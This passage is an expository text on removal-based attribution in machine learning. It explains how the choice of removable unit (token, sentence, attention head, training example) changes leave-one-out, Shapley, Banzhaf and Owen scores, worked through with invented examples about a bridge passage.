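# How the choice of removable unit shapes attribution conclusions

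## Attribution by removing parts

Attribution, in machine learning, is the task of finding out which parts of a system, or of the material it works from, are responsible for something the system did. The most direct way is to remove a part and see what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published explanation methods, including several of the most widely used, are versions of this procedure. The paper connects it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with an otherwise similar case where it is absent. The 26 methods differ in how they remove a part, which outcome they measure and how they combine the measurements into a score, but all of them require first deciding what counts as one part.

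Suppose a language model receives this six-sentence passage:

> (1) The Harrow footbridge crosses the river below the old mill. (2) The bridge opened in 1934. (3) The deck is 90 metres long. (4) The railings are green. (5) About 2,000 people cross on a weekday. (6) Anglers fish from the bank underneath.

A user asks when the bridge opened and how long it is, and the model replies that it opened in 1934 and is 90 metres long. A human reader would say the answer came from sentences 2 and 3. To test whether the model relied on them, an experimenter can delete a sentence and compute how probable the same answer is without it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "context attribution" for the task of identifying which parts of the context a model relied on.

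Removing parts of a passage tests what caused the model's answer, which can differ from what supports it. If the model had already learned the opening date in training, deleting sentence 2 might not change the answer, even though sentence 2 plainly supports it. Deletion can also identify a sentence that led to a wrong answer because the model misread it, even though nothing in the passage supports that answer.

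### Units and scores

A *unit* is whatever a study removes or keeps as one piece. In the bridge example, each sentence is a unit. A *partition* divides the whole into units that do not overlap. The six sentences form one partition of the passage. Its individual words form a finer partition, and two blocks of three sentences form a coarser one.

The *value function* v(S) is the outcome measured when only the units in the set S are present. For the bridge passage, let v(S) be the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives its original answer when it sees only the sentences in S. Write N for the set of all units. The *leave-one-out score* of unit i is the drop in the outcome when i goes and everything else stays:

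$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it is a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the units one at a time, in some order, and noting how much v rises when unit i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that rise over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

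Here n is the number of units, π runs over all n! orders, and the indexed set P contains the units that come before i in the order π. Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in v between keeping all the units and removing them all, but leave-one-out scores do not necessarily add up to this difference.

The numbers in this example are invented. The log-probability of the answer is −1 with the full passage, −6 without sentence 2, −4 without sentence 3, and −9 without both. The other four sentences make no difference in any combination. The leave-one-out score is therefore −1 − (−6) = 5 for sentence 2 and −1 − (−4) = 3 for sentence 3. The Shapley values are the same, because sentence 2 raises the log-probability by 5 whether it is added before or after sentence 3, and sentence 3 likewise always raises it by 3. The two scores add up to 8, the full difference between −9 and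 −1, because each sentence affects different words of the answer, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words.

In real passages, the effects of removing sentences sometimes roughly add up. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mostly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

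The two scores require very different numbers of runs. Leave-one-out takes one run per unit plus one with everything in place, or seven runs for the bridge passage. An exact Shapley value takes a run for every subset, which means 64 runs for six sentences and an impossible number for 98, so researchers estimate scores instead. For the Antarctica text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted random sets of sentences 32 times, fitted a simple additive model to the results, and used its weights as the scores.

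### Interaction

An *interaction* is the amount by which the joint effect of several units differs from the sum of their separate effects. One kind is *redundancy*, where either unit can produce the effect alone, so removing one changes little. For example, someone who sets two alarm clocks for seven will still wake up if one fails. Another is *synergy*, where removing any one unit eliminates the whole effect, as with a safe-deposit box that needs both the customer's key and the bank's key to open.

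We can add redundancy to the bridge passage by replacing the sentence about the railings with "A plaque on the bridge gives 1934 as the year of opening." To add synergy instead, we can change sentence 2 to "Work on the bridge began in 1931" and sentence 4 to "It opened three years later." As an idealisation, we assume that the model loses 5 units of log-probability exactly when it can no longer work out the year.

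| Relation of sentences 2 and 4 | Loss when one goes | Gain when one arrives without the other | Loss when both go | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: both state the year | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Synergy: start date and duration | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

In the redundant passage, leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, so a careless analyst would conclude that the date did not come from the text. Covert and colleagues warn that removing inputs one at a time can give near-zero scores to a group of correlated inputs that matter a great deal together. In the passage with synergy, leave-one-out instead overstates the sentences' combined effect. Each sentence scores 5, for a total of 10, although removing both would lose only 5.

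Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it accounts for interactions and still divides up the full amount. That is an advantage, but in the last column of the table, two opposite situations receive identical scores. An editor who sees 2.5 beside a sentence cannot know whether cutting the sentence would do no harm or ruin the answer.

The sign of an interaction depends on whether it is calculated from losses or gains. If it is the loss from removing both parts minus the losses from removing each alone, redundancy is positive (5 − 0 − 0 = 5) and synergy is negative (5 − 5 − 5 = −5). The signs swap if the calculation uses gains from adding parts to nothing. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers (2026)*, a comparison of systems that fetch documents for a language model, uses positive numbers for redundancy, but other papers do the opposite, so it is worth checking which convention a paper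 uses.

Neither kind of interaction is unusual. *MaxShapley (2025)*, which proposes a way to share credit among the web pages behind an AI-written search answer, starts from the observation that such pages both complement and repeat one another. Five pages that state the same fact, for example, are redundant sources for it.

### Needed, or enough?

"Was this part needed?" and "would this part be enough?" are different questions, and the table above already contains both. Leave-one-out tests need: everything else is in place, and one unit goes. The test for being enough starts from the other end, with everything absent, and brings in one unit alone:

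$$v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

Removing a unit tests whether it is needed, and keeping only that unit tests whether it is enough. A redundant unit is enough but not needed, while the reverse is true of a unit that works only in combination with others. The two tests are guaranteed to give the same number only when units don't interact.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a technique that copies internal signals from a neural network's run on one prompt into its run on another. Copying signals from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which parts the behaviour needs. Copying normal signals into a run on the altered prompt shows which parts are enough to restore it. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical network in which part C is active only if parts A and B both are. Disturbing either A or B breaks the behaviour, so the first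 test identifies both. Restoring only one of them has no effect, so the second test misses both. If C instead requires only one of A and B, the second test identifies both and the first misses them.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) makes the same distinction for training data. Most methods for scoring training examples identify the most necessary ones, those whose removal would hurt performance even if many others remained. A *coreset* is a small selection that is sufficient to stand in for the full data. If several examples are equally good, a coreset method may keep one and skip the rest as redundant, so an example's absence from the coreset is poor evidence that it had no value.

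### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and several later sections describe removing pieces of them. A transformer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. That list, updated as it passes through the model's layers, is the *residual stream*. Each layer contains a set of *attention heads*, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an *MLP block* (short for multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler kind of network), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. The MLP block contains *neurons*, which are single computing elements. One block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers per position (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Every head and every MLP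 block adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token's numbers and all the outputs so far. The model converts the final sum into probabilities for the next token.

This additive design makes it easy to remove one head's output from the sum. But the effects of removing several parts may not add up, because each removal alters the stream that every later layer receives, and those layers may respond differently. Here, *component* means an attention head or a whole MLP block, and *ablation* means removing a part of a model by replacing its activity with zero, an average, or the activity from another input.

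A toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how these parts work together. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the probability of "Prize". The head, the neuron and the numbers representing both words are all needed. Yet restoring the neuron's output alone is enough to bring "Prize" back, because that output already reflects the earlier steps. Tests of whether a part is enough therefore tend to favour parts late in a computation. This bias matters when a study reports finding *the* place where a model does something.

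Neurons make awkward units because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a *learned feature*, which they hope stands for one concept. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used autoencoders with about 32,000 features for GPT-2's residual stream of 768 numbers, and removed a feature by subtracting its contribution from the stream.

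### Four ladders of units

Researchers remove parts of a model's input, the model itself, its training data, or the sequence of actions for which it earned a reward. Each has its own units, ranging from fine to coarse.

| Whole | Fine | Middle | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | token, word | sentence | passage |
| Model | neuron or learned feature | attention head or MLP block | layer |
| Training data | example | group of examples | everything from one owner |
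| Course of action | generated token | reasoning step | turn |

The units that can be removed from an input are nested, with tokens making up words and words making up sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly removed sentences, but say the best unit depends on the application. When they removed single words instead, their additive model predicted the effect of random deletions less well. They suggest two possible reasons. A statement may depend on many separate words, and words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. If the second reason is right, splitting sentences into words put words that interact into separate units.

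Model units nest less neatly. Neurons sit inside an MLP block, and heads and blocks sit inside a layer, but a learned feature taken from the residual stream belongs to no single component, because the stream is a sum of many components' outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, distinguishes components, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. A study that switches from heads to learned features has therefore changed the kind of unit as well as its size. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse units and then moving to finer ones. This saves effort, but an analyst who discards a coarse unit because removing it changed little may be discarding half of a redundant pair.

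Removing training data requires retraining the model. An example's leave-one-out score is the model's error on a test case when trained without the example, minus its error when trained with it. Scoring n examples exactly takes n + 1 trained models. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples generally act as a group, whose combined effect can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects. Redundancy among training examples takes this form. An owner, such as a publisher or a hospital, may hold examples from many such groups, or only part of one.

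The last set of units comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outcomes. *Credit* is the share of the final reward assigned to a token, a step or a turn, where a turn is one complete response or action by the model before its environment responds. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering setup in which the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. When success or failure is known only at the end, some common training methods give every token in an attempt the same credit. An action has no natural blank to replace it, so a causal test compares the reward after the actual action with the reward after a substitute, starting from the same situation. The score therefore measures the action's effect relative to the chosen substitute.

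In the first version of the bridge passage, where nothing interacts, an analyst could merge sentences 2 and 3 into one unit and give it a score of 8, the sum of 5 and 3. The choice of partition would change the report's level of detail but not its substance. When parts interact, the choice can change the substance too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model with an input that exactly duplicates another, and finds that the relative importance of the remaining inputs can depend on whether the analyst counts the duplicate as a separate unit. Two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could then disagree. Zhang wants authors who assign credit to state their unit and show that their conclusions hold under other plausible choices.

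## What merging and splitting units does to the scores

Merging two units can change the scores and the ranking of the units, even though the passage contains the same words and the value function v returns the same number for every combination the analyst can still test. Two invented examples, with three sentences each, show how.

In Example 1, sentences a and b both state the year in which a bridge opened, and sentence c gives its length. Let v be 10 if at least one of a and b is present, plus 6 if c is present. Removing a or b alone leaves v unchanged because the other remains, while removing c lowers v by 6, so the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 6. For the Shapley values, adding a raises v by 10 if b has not yet been added and by 0 otherwise, which averages to 5 over all orderings. The same holds for b, and adding c always raises v by 6, so the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 6. Both methods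 rank c highest.

If we merge a and b into one unit, removing that unit causes a drop of 10 and removing c causes a drop of 6. The units no longer interact, so their Shapley values are also 10 and 6, and c moves from first place to last.

In Example 2, all three sentences state the year, and v is 12 if any of them is present. The first sentence added raises v by 12, and the others add nothing. Each sentence comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 4. After a and b merge, each of the two remaining units comes first in half the orders and scores 6. The merge therefore lowers the combined score of a and b from 8 to 6 and raises c's score from 4 to 6, even though c itself is unchanged.

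| | a | b | c | a and b merged | c after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Example 1, Shapley | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Example 2, leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Example 2, Shapley | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The reversal in Example 1 has a different cause under each method. With Shapley values, the merged unit's score of 10 is the sum of the single scores, 5 and 5, so anyone who had those scores could have predicted the reversal. With leave-one-out, both units score 0 on their own but 10 when merged, which no one could have predicted from the single scores.

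### Two scores for a group

These examples use two ways to score a group. The *sum-of-members score* adds up the members' separate scores. The *group-as-one score* treats the whole group as a single unit. In Example 2, the Shapley sum-of-members score for a and b is 8, and the group-as-one score is 6.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend the group-as-one score for explaining predictions from many inputs. Their method is the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of single inputs. Putting 50 inputs into five groups cuts the computation by a factor of more than ten trillion and gives a result people can understand. For a model that predicts car insurance claims from 23 inputs, Jullum and colleagues sorted the inputs into personal information, track record and details of the car. One customer had ten points on his driving record and had lost his licence within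 the past seven years, and the track record group raised his predicted risk considerably.

They see no reason to prefer the sum-of-members score, which takes longer to compute. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, argue that it is the only fair score for paying owners of training data. This section covers when the two scores differ and by how much, leaving that dispute to the later section on training data.

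### Why the scores change

The economist John Harsanyi found a way to break v into pieces that makes this easy to see. The *Harsanyi dividend* of a set of units is the part of v that is due to exactly that set, after subtracting whatever its smaller subsets already account for. Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, give the definition, in which λ stands for the dividend and v(∅) is zero:

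$$\lambda_T = v(T) - \sum_{S \subsetneq T,\; S \neq \varnothing} \lambda_S$$

The dividend of a single unit is what it brings alone. The dividend of a pair is its interaction, calculated from gains. The Shapley value divides every dividend equally among the units in the set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\lambda_T}{|T|}$$

In Example 1, the dividends of a, b and c are 10, 10 and 6. The pair {a, b} has a dividend of 10 − 10 − 10 = −10, which cancels the double counting of the year. All other sets have a dividend of zero. Sentence a therefore gets 10 − 10/2 = 5, as before. In Example 2, each single sentence has a dividend of 12, each of the three pairs has −12, and the set of all three has 12 − 36 + 36 = 12. Sentence a therefore gets 12 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 4.

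Next, suppose the members of some group merge. Take a set with k members inside the group and m units outside it. Before the merge, its dividend appears when all k + m units are present, and the Shapley value cuts it into k + m equal shares, of which the group holds k. After the merge, the dividend appears when the merged unit and the m outsiders are present. That makes 1 + m shares, and the group holds one. The group's portion goes from k/(k + m) to 1/(1 + m). Adding up over all sets T that contain at least one member of the group gives the total change:

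$$\text{group-as-one} - \text{sum-of-members} = -\sum_{T} \lambda_T\,\frac{m\,(k-1)}{(k+m)(1+m)}$$

The fraction is zero if k = 1 or m = 0, so the group's total changes only through interactions that join at least two of its members to at least one outsider.

Both examples fit. In Example 1, the only interaction is between a and b, with no outsider, so the pair's total stays at 10. In Example 2, the only set that changes the pair's total is {a, b, c}, with k = 2 and m = 1. The pair loses 1/6 of the dividend of 12, so its total falls from 8 to 6. Sentence c gains 2, because Shapley values always add up to the full amount.

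An analyst who knew that all interactions were between pairs of units could therefore merge any units without changing any Shapley total. Besner (2021), in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*, proves a narrower result. If neither of two players affects what the other adds, merging them leaves everyone else's Shapley value unchanged, and the merged player receives exactly the pair's sum. The formula also covers players that do affect each other, as a and b do strongly in Example 1.

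Merging units changes the total in more cases under leave-one-out. Removing a unit destroys every dividend it has a part in, so each member's score includes the whole of any dividend it shares. If k members share a dividend, adding their scores counts it k times, while scoring the group as one unit counts it once. Any interaction between members is therefore enough to change the group's total, whether or not outsiders are involved, which is how two scores of 0 became a group score of 10. Outsiders' scores don't change, because removing c from the passage has the same effect whether a and b count as one unit or two.

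### How often the two group scores differ

Jullum and colleagues prove that the two Shapley-based group scores agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and inputs in different groups are statistically independent. They add that real data rarely meet these conditions.

They also ran simulations with ten inputs in either three or five groups. With a linear model and independent inputs, the two scores agreed except for sampling noise. They still agreed when the model included products of two inputs from different groups, even though such products break the condition about separate functions. This follows from the dividend formula, because a product of two independent inputs creates an interaction between one member of each group, so k is 1. As the correlation between inputs rose towards 0.9, the gap between the scores grew, and it grew more with three large groups than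 with five small ones.

Jullum and colleagues reported a large difference for a non-linear model that also combined inputs only in pairs, even when the inputs were independent. By the formula, the exact difference should be zero there too. The gap is probably estimation error, because they estimated each value of v from 1,000 random draws and the non-linear terms vary much more than the linear ones.

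Correlation matters because these studies define v(S) as the model's average prediction given the values of the inputs in S. When inputs are correlated, knowing one helps predict the others, so they can interact in v even if the model just adds them up. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect of correlation with a model that multiplies input 2 by input 3 and ignores input 1. Input 1 helps to predict input 2, and input 3 is independent of both. All three average zero.

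Suppose, with invented values, that input 2 is 2 and input 3 is 6, so the prediction is 12, and that the value of input 2 estimated from input 1 is 1. Then v is 12 whenever inputs 2 and 3 are both known, 6 when only inputs 1 and 3 are known, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values of inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 7, so inputs 1 and 2 have a sum-of-members score of 5. If they are merged, the pair and input 3 each score 6. The pair gains 1 because the set of all three inputs has a dividend of −6, and merging changes the pair's score by minus one sixth of that dividend.

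### When the group gains and when it loses

Whether units are redundant or complementary does not determine whether they gain or lose by merging. In each row below, three sentences produce an outcome of 12 under a different condition, and two of them, a and b, then merge.

| v is 12 when | Shapley values of a, b, c | Dividend of {a, b, c} | After a and b merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one is present | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 6 and 6 |
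| all three are present | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 6 and 6 |
| at least two are present | 4, 4, 4 | −24 | 12 and 0 |

The top row is Example 2, which has complete redundancy, and the middle row has complete synergy. The pair loses 2 in both. The bottom row could describe a case where a gives the year work on the bridge began, b gives the year it ended, c gives how long it took, and the model has to state all three. Any two of these sentences are enough. Once a and b are merged into a single unit, that unit is enough on its own, and c never adds anything.

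With three units, the dividend of the full set is the amount by which adding c changes the interaction between a and b. That interaction rises from −12 to 0 in the top row and from 0 to 12 in the middle row. Both increases are 12, so merging a and b lowers the pair's score by a sixth of 12. In the bottom row, the interaction falls from 12 to −12, so merging raises the pair's score by a sixth of 24. In the economics of bargaining, *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) shows that whether two players profit from merging under the Shapley value and related rules depends on a condition on such third differences.

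The result in the middle row is a well-known puzzle. Besner recounts Harsanyi's observation that, in simple bargaining, players who join to act as one end up worse off relative to the rest. One explanation in that literature is that they have traded several "rights to talk" for one. This makes sense for negotiators, but sentences don't bargain, so an analyst who merges them needs another reason to think the lower score is correct.

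Merging duplicates can raise their total score as well as lower it. Suppose sentence d says that the bridge took three years to build, while e and f both say that work began in 1931. The model can work out the opening year, worth 12, if it has d and at least one of e and f. The Shapley values are 8 for d and 2 each for e and f. If the analyst merges e and f, or leaves f out of the list of units because it repeats e, d's score falls to 6 and the total for the starting year rises from 4 to 6. This is Kumar and colleagues' duplicate-input problem. In their algebra, when the duplicate is counted, the other input's score is one third of what it adds alone plus two thirds of what it adds when the duplicated information is already present. Without the duplicate, both weights are one half. The other input's score therefore changes by a sixth of the interaction between the two kinds of information,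 and stays the same if they don't interact.

### Splitting a unit

Splitting a unit uses the same formula in reverse, but it requires new measurements because the analyst has to find out what each half does without the other. Merging a and b requires only values of v that the finer study already uses.

Suppose a coarse study finds that a two-sentence unit is worth 10 and a separate sentence c is worth 6. If the two sentences are redundant (Example 1), their leave-one-out scores are 0 and 0. If the 10 requires both sentences, the scores are 10 and 10. If each sentence independently contributes half, the scores are 5 and 5. Sentence c ranks last when both sentences are required and first in the other two cases. The coarse study is compatible with all three. The Shapley values of the two sentences are 5 and 5 in every case, so the Shapley ranking does not change. Miroshnikov and colleagues list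 as one drawback of the group-as-one score that knowing it does not help to compute scores for single inputs.

### The Banzhaf value

There is a scoring rule that does keep a pair's total fixed under merging. The *Banzhaf value* of a unit is the average rise in v when the unit joins, over all subsets of the other units, with equal weight on each subset:

$$\mathrm{Ba}_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

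This is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide whether each other unit is present. In Example 2, sentence a adds 12 only if b and c are both absent, which happens a quarter of the time, so each sentence scores 3. After a and b merge, each of the two remaining units adds 12 only if the other is absent, which happens half the time, so each scores 6. The merged unit's score equals the sum of the separate scores of a and b, 3 + 3 = 6.

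Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, characterised the rule by what happens to scores when two players merge. As Casajus and Takeng state the theorem, the Banzhaf value is the only rule that preserves the summed score of any two merging players and gives the standard solution for two-player games, in which each player gets their own worth plus half of the interaction between them.

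This again follows from the dividends. Under the Banzhaf value, each unit in a set of t units receives 1/2^(t−1) of the set's dividend. If a set contains both merging units and m others, each of the two receives 1/2^(m+1), for a total of 1/2^m. After the merge, the set has m+1 units, so the merged unit also receives 1/2^m.

However, the merge doubles the share of that dividend that goes to a unit outside the pair, because the set is now smaller by one. In Example 2, c goes from 3 to 6. The pair's score stays the same, but it used to be twice c's score and now equals it, so the comparison the analyst is likely to report has changed. The scores added up to 9 before the merge and 12 after it, while v(N) was 12 throughout.

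The guarantee also covers only two units at a time. Merging all three sentences of Example 2 gives a single unit with a score of 12, while the sentences' separate scores sum to 9. The table shows the share of a set's dividend that a group receives under each of the three rules when the set contains k members of the group and m outsiders.

| Rule | Members' shares added up | Merged unit's share | Sets through which the group's total can change |
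|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | k | 1 | two or more members |
| Shapley | k/(k + m) | 1/(1 + m) | two or more members and an outsider |
| Banzhaf | k/2^(k+m−1) | 1/2^m | three or more members |

Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proved that no rule can have the Banzhaf value's neutrality and scores that add up to the full amount, as Shapley values do, while also giving zero to a unit that never changes the outcome.

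A simpler argument, which assumes instead that interchangeable units get equal scores, shows the conflict in Example 2. After any two sentences merge, the two remaining units are interchangeable, so each must score 6. Neutrality then requires every pair of sentences to have a total of 6 before the merge. That is possible only if each sentence scores 3, its Banzhaf value, but then the scores add up to 9 instead of the required 12. In an earlier working paper, van den Brink also identified the linear rules that satisfy neutrality and distribute all of v(N). They divide it in proportions fixed in advance, regardless of what the units contribute, so they would be useless for attribution.

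### Scoring members within a grouping

Sometimes an analyst wants both levels at once, for example a score for each document and for each sentence in it, with the sentence scores adding up to the document's. The *Owen value* does this for a partition chosen beforehand. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a unit adds over possible orders of arrival, but it uses only those orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. Miroshnikov and colleagues write it as

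$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{R}\sum_{T} \frac{r!\,(g-r-1)!}{g!}\,\frac{t!\,(s-t-1)!}{s!}\left[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\right]$$

Here g is the number of groups and s is the size of unit i's own group. R runs over every choice of r other groups, and the indexed Q contains all the units in those groups. T runs over every choice of t other units from i's group. Each of the other groups is therefore entirely present or entirely absent, while i's own group can be partly present.

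Miroshnikov and colleagues also describe the calculation in two steps. The first replaces the whole group with each of its subsets in turn and computes that subset's Shapley value, with the other groups as the other players. The second treats those values as a new value function and divides it among the group's members by the ordinary Shapley rule. The members' Owen values add up to the score the group gets as a single unit. In Example 2, with a and b in a group, a and b get 3 each and c gets 6. With 50 inputs in five groups of ten, the method needs on the order of 2 to the power 15 evaluations, or about 33,000, instead of 2 to the power 50.

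The drawback is that a unit's score now depends on the other units. In the earlier example of three sentences about the building work, d is necessary and e and f are duplicates.

| Grouping | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary Shapley values) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| e with f | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| d with e | 9 | 3 | 0 |

If d and e form a group, f is added either before both of them, when it is useless without d, or after both, when e has already supplied the year. So f scores zero, while e, its exact duplicate, scores 3. That would be reasonable if d and e came from one document, f came from another, and the question was what the second document added, but it would be absurd as a description of what e and f say.

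Even for a fixed grouping, there is more than one way to divide the group's score. The *two-step Shapley value*, which Miroshnikov and colleagues discuss alongside the Owen value, first scores the members as if no other group existed. It then divides equally among them any difference between the group-as-one score and v for the group alone. If d and e form a group, each gets 6, because both are indispensable without f. The Owen value gives d 9 and e 3, because it also counts cases where f takes e's place.

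### What no scoring rule can do

No sensible scoring rule can always make the ranking of single units agree with the ranking of groups. The rankings can conflict even when units don't interact. If three such units are worth 5, 5 and 6, the third ranks first, but it falls behind when the other two merge into a group worth 10. Dividing each group's score by its number of members would fix this case, since the merged pair would score 5. But it would give the wrong result in Example 2, where the three sentences are interchangeable and the merged pair would average 3 against 6 for c.

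Scores for individual units don't contain enough information to determine the scores after a merge, so a better formula won't solve the problem. Consider two passages, each with three sentences a, b and c, where any one sentence is enough in the first passage and any two are enough in the second. The sentences in each passage are interchangeable, so a rule that treats like units alike must give them equal scores. In both passages, the Shapley values are 4, 4 and 4, and the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0. After a and b merge, the merged unit and c still tie in the first passage, because either is enough. In the second, the merged unit is enough by itself and c adds nothing. Since the original scores are the same in both cases, comparing the merged unit with c requires measuring v with only a and b present, and again with only c present. The later section on testing conclusions covers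 how to estimate such interactions at realistic scale.

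## Choosing the unit and the way to remove it

Merging or splitting units can reverse a ranking, so an analyst should have reasons for a partition before seeing any scores. Most of those reasons come from answering five questions, though the answers often conflict.

### What decision will the answer serve?

Suppose a company's support chatbot quotes a refund policy that ended last year. If the company can only delete documents from the chatbot's library, it should score whole documents. If staff can rewrite a document, they need to know which sentence caused the error. An AI developer that pays publishers for training text sends one payment to each, so the effect of removing everything a publisher supplied is more relevant to the payment than the effect of removing one article.

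Choosing a unit is harder for someone who wants to edit a model's weights, because the place where a model does something may not be the best place to change it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units researchers use inside models and cites a finding that causal tests do not identify the best locations for edits. An engineer should therefore compare trial edits as well as removals.

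### Can the unit change by itself, and in only one way?

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) invented a medical example to show what goes wrong when a manipulation is ambiguous. In the example, researchers find that high total cholesterol appears to cause heart disease and recommend lowering it. But total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, with HDL, which prevents it. The table gives the risk of heart disease in two versions of the example.

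| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk, version 1 | Risk, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In version 1, a diet that brings total cholesterol to medium leaves a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how it changes each kind of cholesterol. People who have medium cholesterol without any diet have an average risk of about 0.61, given how common each kind is in the example. A randomised trial of one diet would give a single number and would not show that another diet could have had the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines consider the full range of possible effects the most informative answer.

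The same unit can have a definite effect on one outcome and an indefinite effect on another. In version 2, both routes to medium cholesterol lead to a heart disease risk of 0.3, so total cholesterol is a good unit for studying that disease. But it is a bad unit for studying another disease in the example, whose probability is 0.2 or 0.9 depending only on HDL.

Deleting a paragraph is unambiguous because it removes every sentence in the paragraph. An intervention is ambiguous when the unit summarises its parts or when the experimenter changes only some of it. For example, "halve the medical text in the training set" doesn't specify which half to remove. An experimenter can set the average activity of two neurons to zero by setting both to 0, or by setting one to 3 and the other to −3. Replacing a sentence is also ambiguous until the experimenter specifies the replacement.

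Whether a change affects one variable or several depends on how we describe the system. Spirtes illustrates this in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* with two particles on a line. Moving one particle changes one variable if the variables are the two positions, but it changes both if the variables are the pair's midpoint and the gap between the particles. Similarly, removing one learned feature from a residual stream of 768 numbers changes one entry in the list of features but can change all 768 numbers.

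### Does what remains resemble what the model has seen?

A language model accepts shorter text, so an experimenter can delete a unit. How well this works depends on the unit's size. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) note that a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Deleting "ending" leaves "sp", which is not a word. Deleting "sp" turns "she cut her spending" into "she cut her ending", which is readable but has a different meaning.

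In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) studied models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Delaunay scored words because the models had three incompatible token vocabularies, so token scores would have referred to different units in different models. The paper also illustrates a problem with deleting tokens, using the blood pressure reading 68/40. Tokenizers often split this reading into several pieces, and if one piece is the slash, deleting it leaves 6840.

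*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences, arguing that deleting tokens damages the syntax and adds noise. Deleting a sentence usually leaves readable text, though the next sentence may become unclear if it refers back to the deleted one, as in "It opened three years later."

Another option is to replace the unit with something else. A mask symbol keeps the other words in their original positions, but Delaunay points out that models that generate text from left to right were not pre-trained with this symbol. One of the methods compared in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, which normally mark the end of a text.

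Miglani and colleagues recommend replacing text with a plausible substitute. In a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, they replace the city with Seattle, but leaving Florida unchanged would put Seattle in the wrong state. They suggest treating the city and state as one unit because the two are highly correlated. Keeping the substitute plausible therefore requires a larger unit here. The resulting score measures the effect of Palm Coast, Florida relative to Seattle, Washington. Averaging over many substitutes makes the score less dependent on any one of them.

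For images and tables, the methods that Covert and colleagues reviewed include blurring part of a picture, filling the gap with a generative model, and drawing a missing value from other records. If a patient's weight is drawn without regard to height, the two values may be an impossible combination. Covert and colleagues argue that draws are consistent with the standard rules of probability only if they take the remaining values into account. Other methods train a separate model for each set of inputs. This avoids giving a model unfamiliar inputs, but the scores then describe a family of models instead of the original one.

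Ablation involves a similar choice of replacement inside a model. The main options are these:

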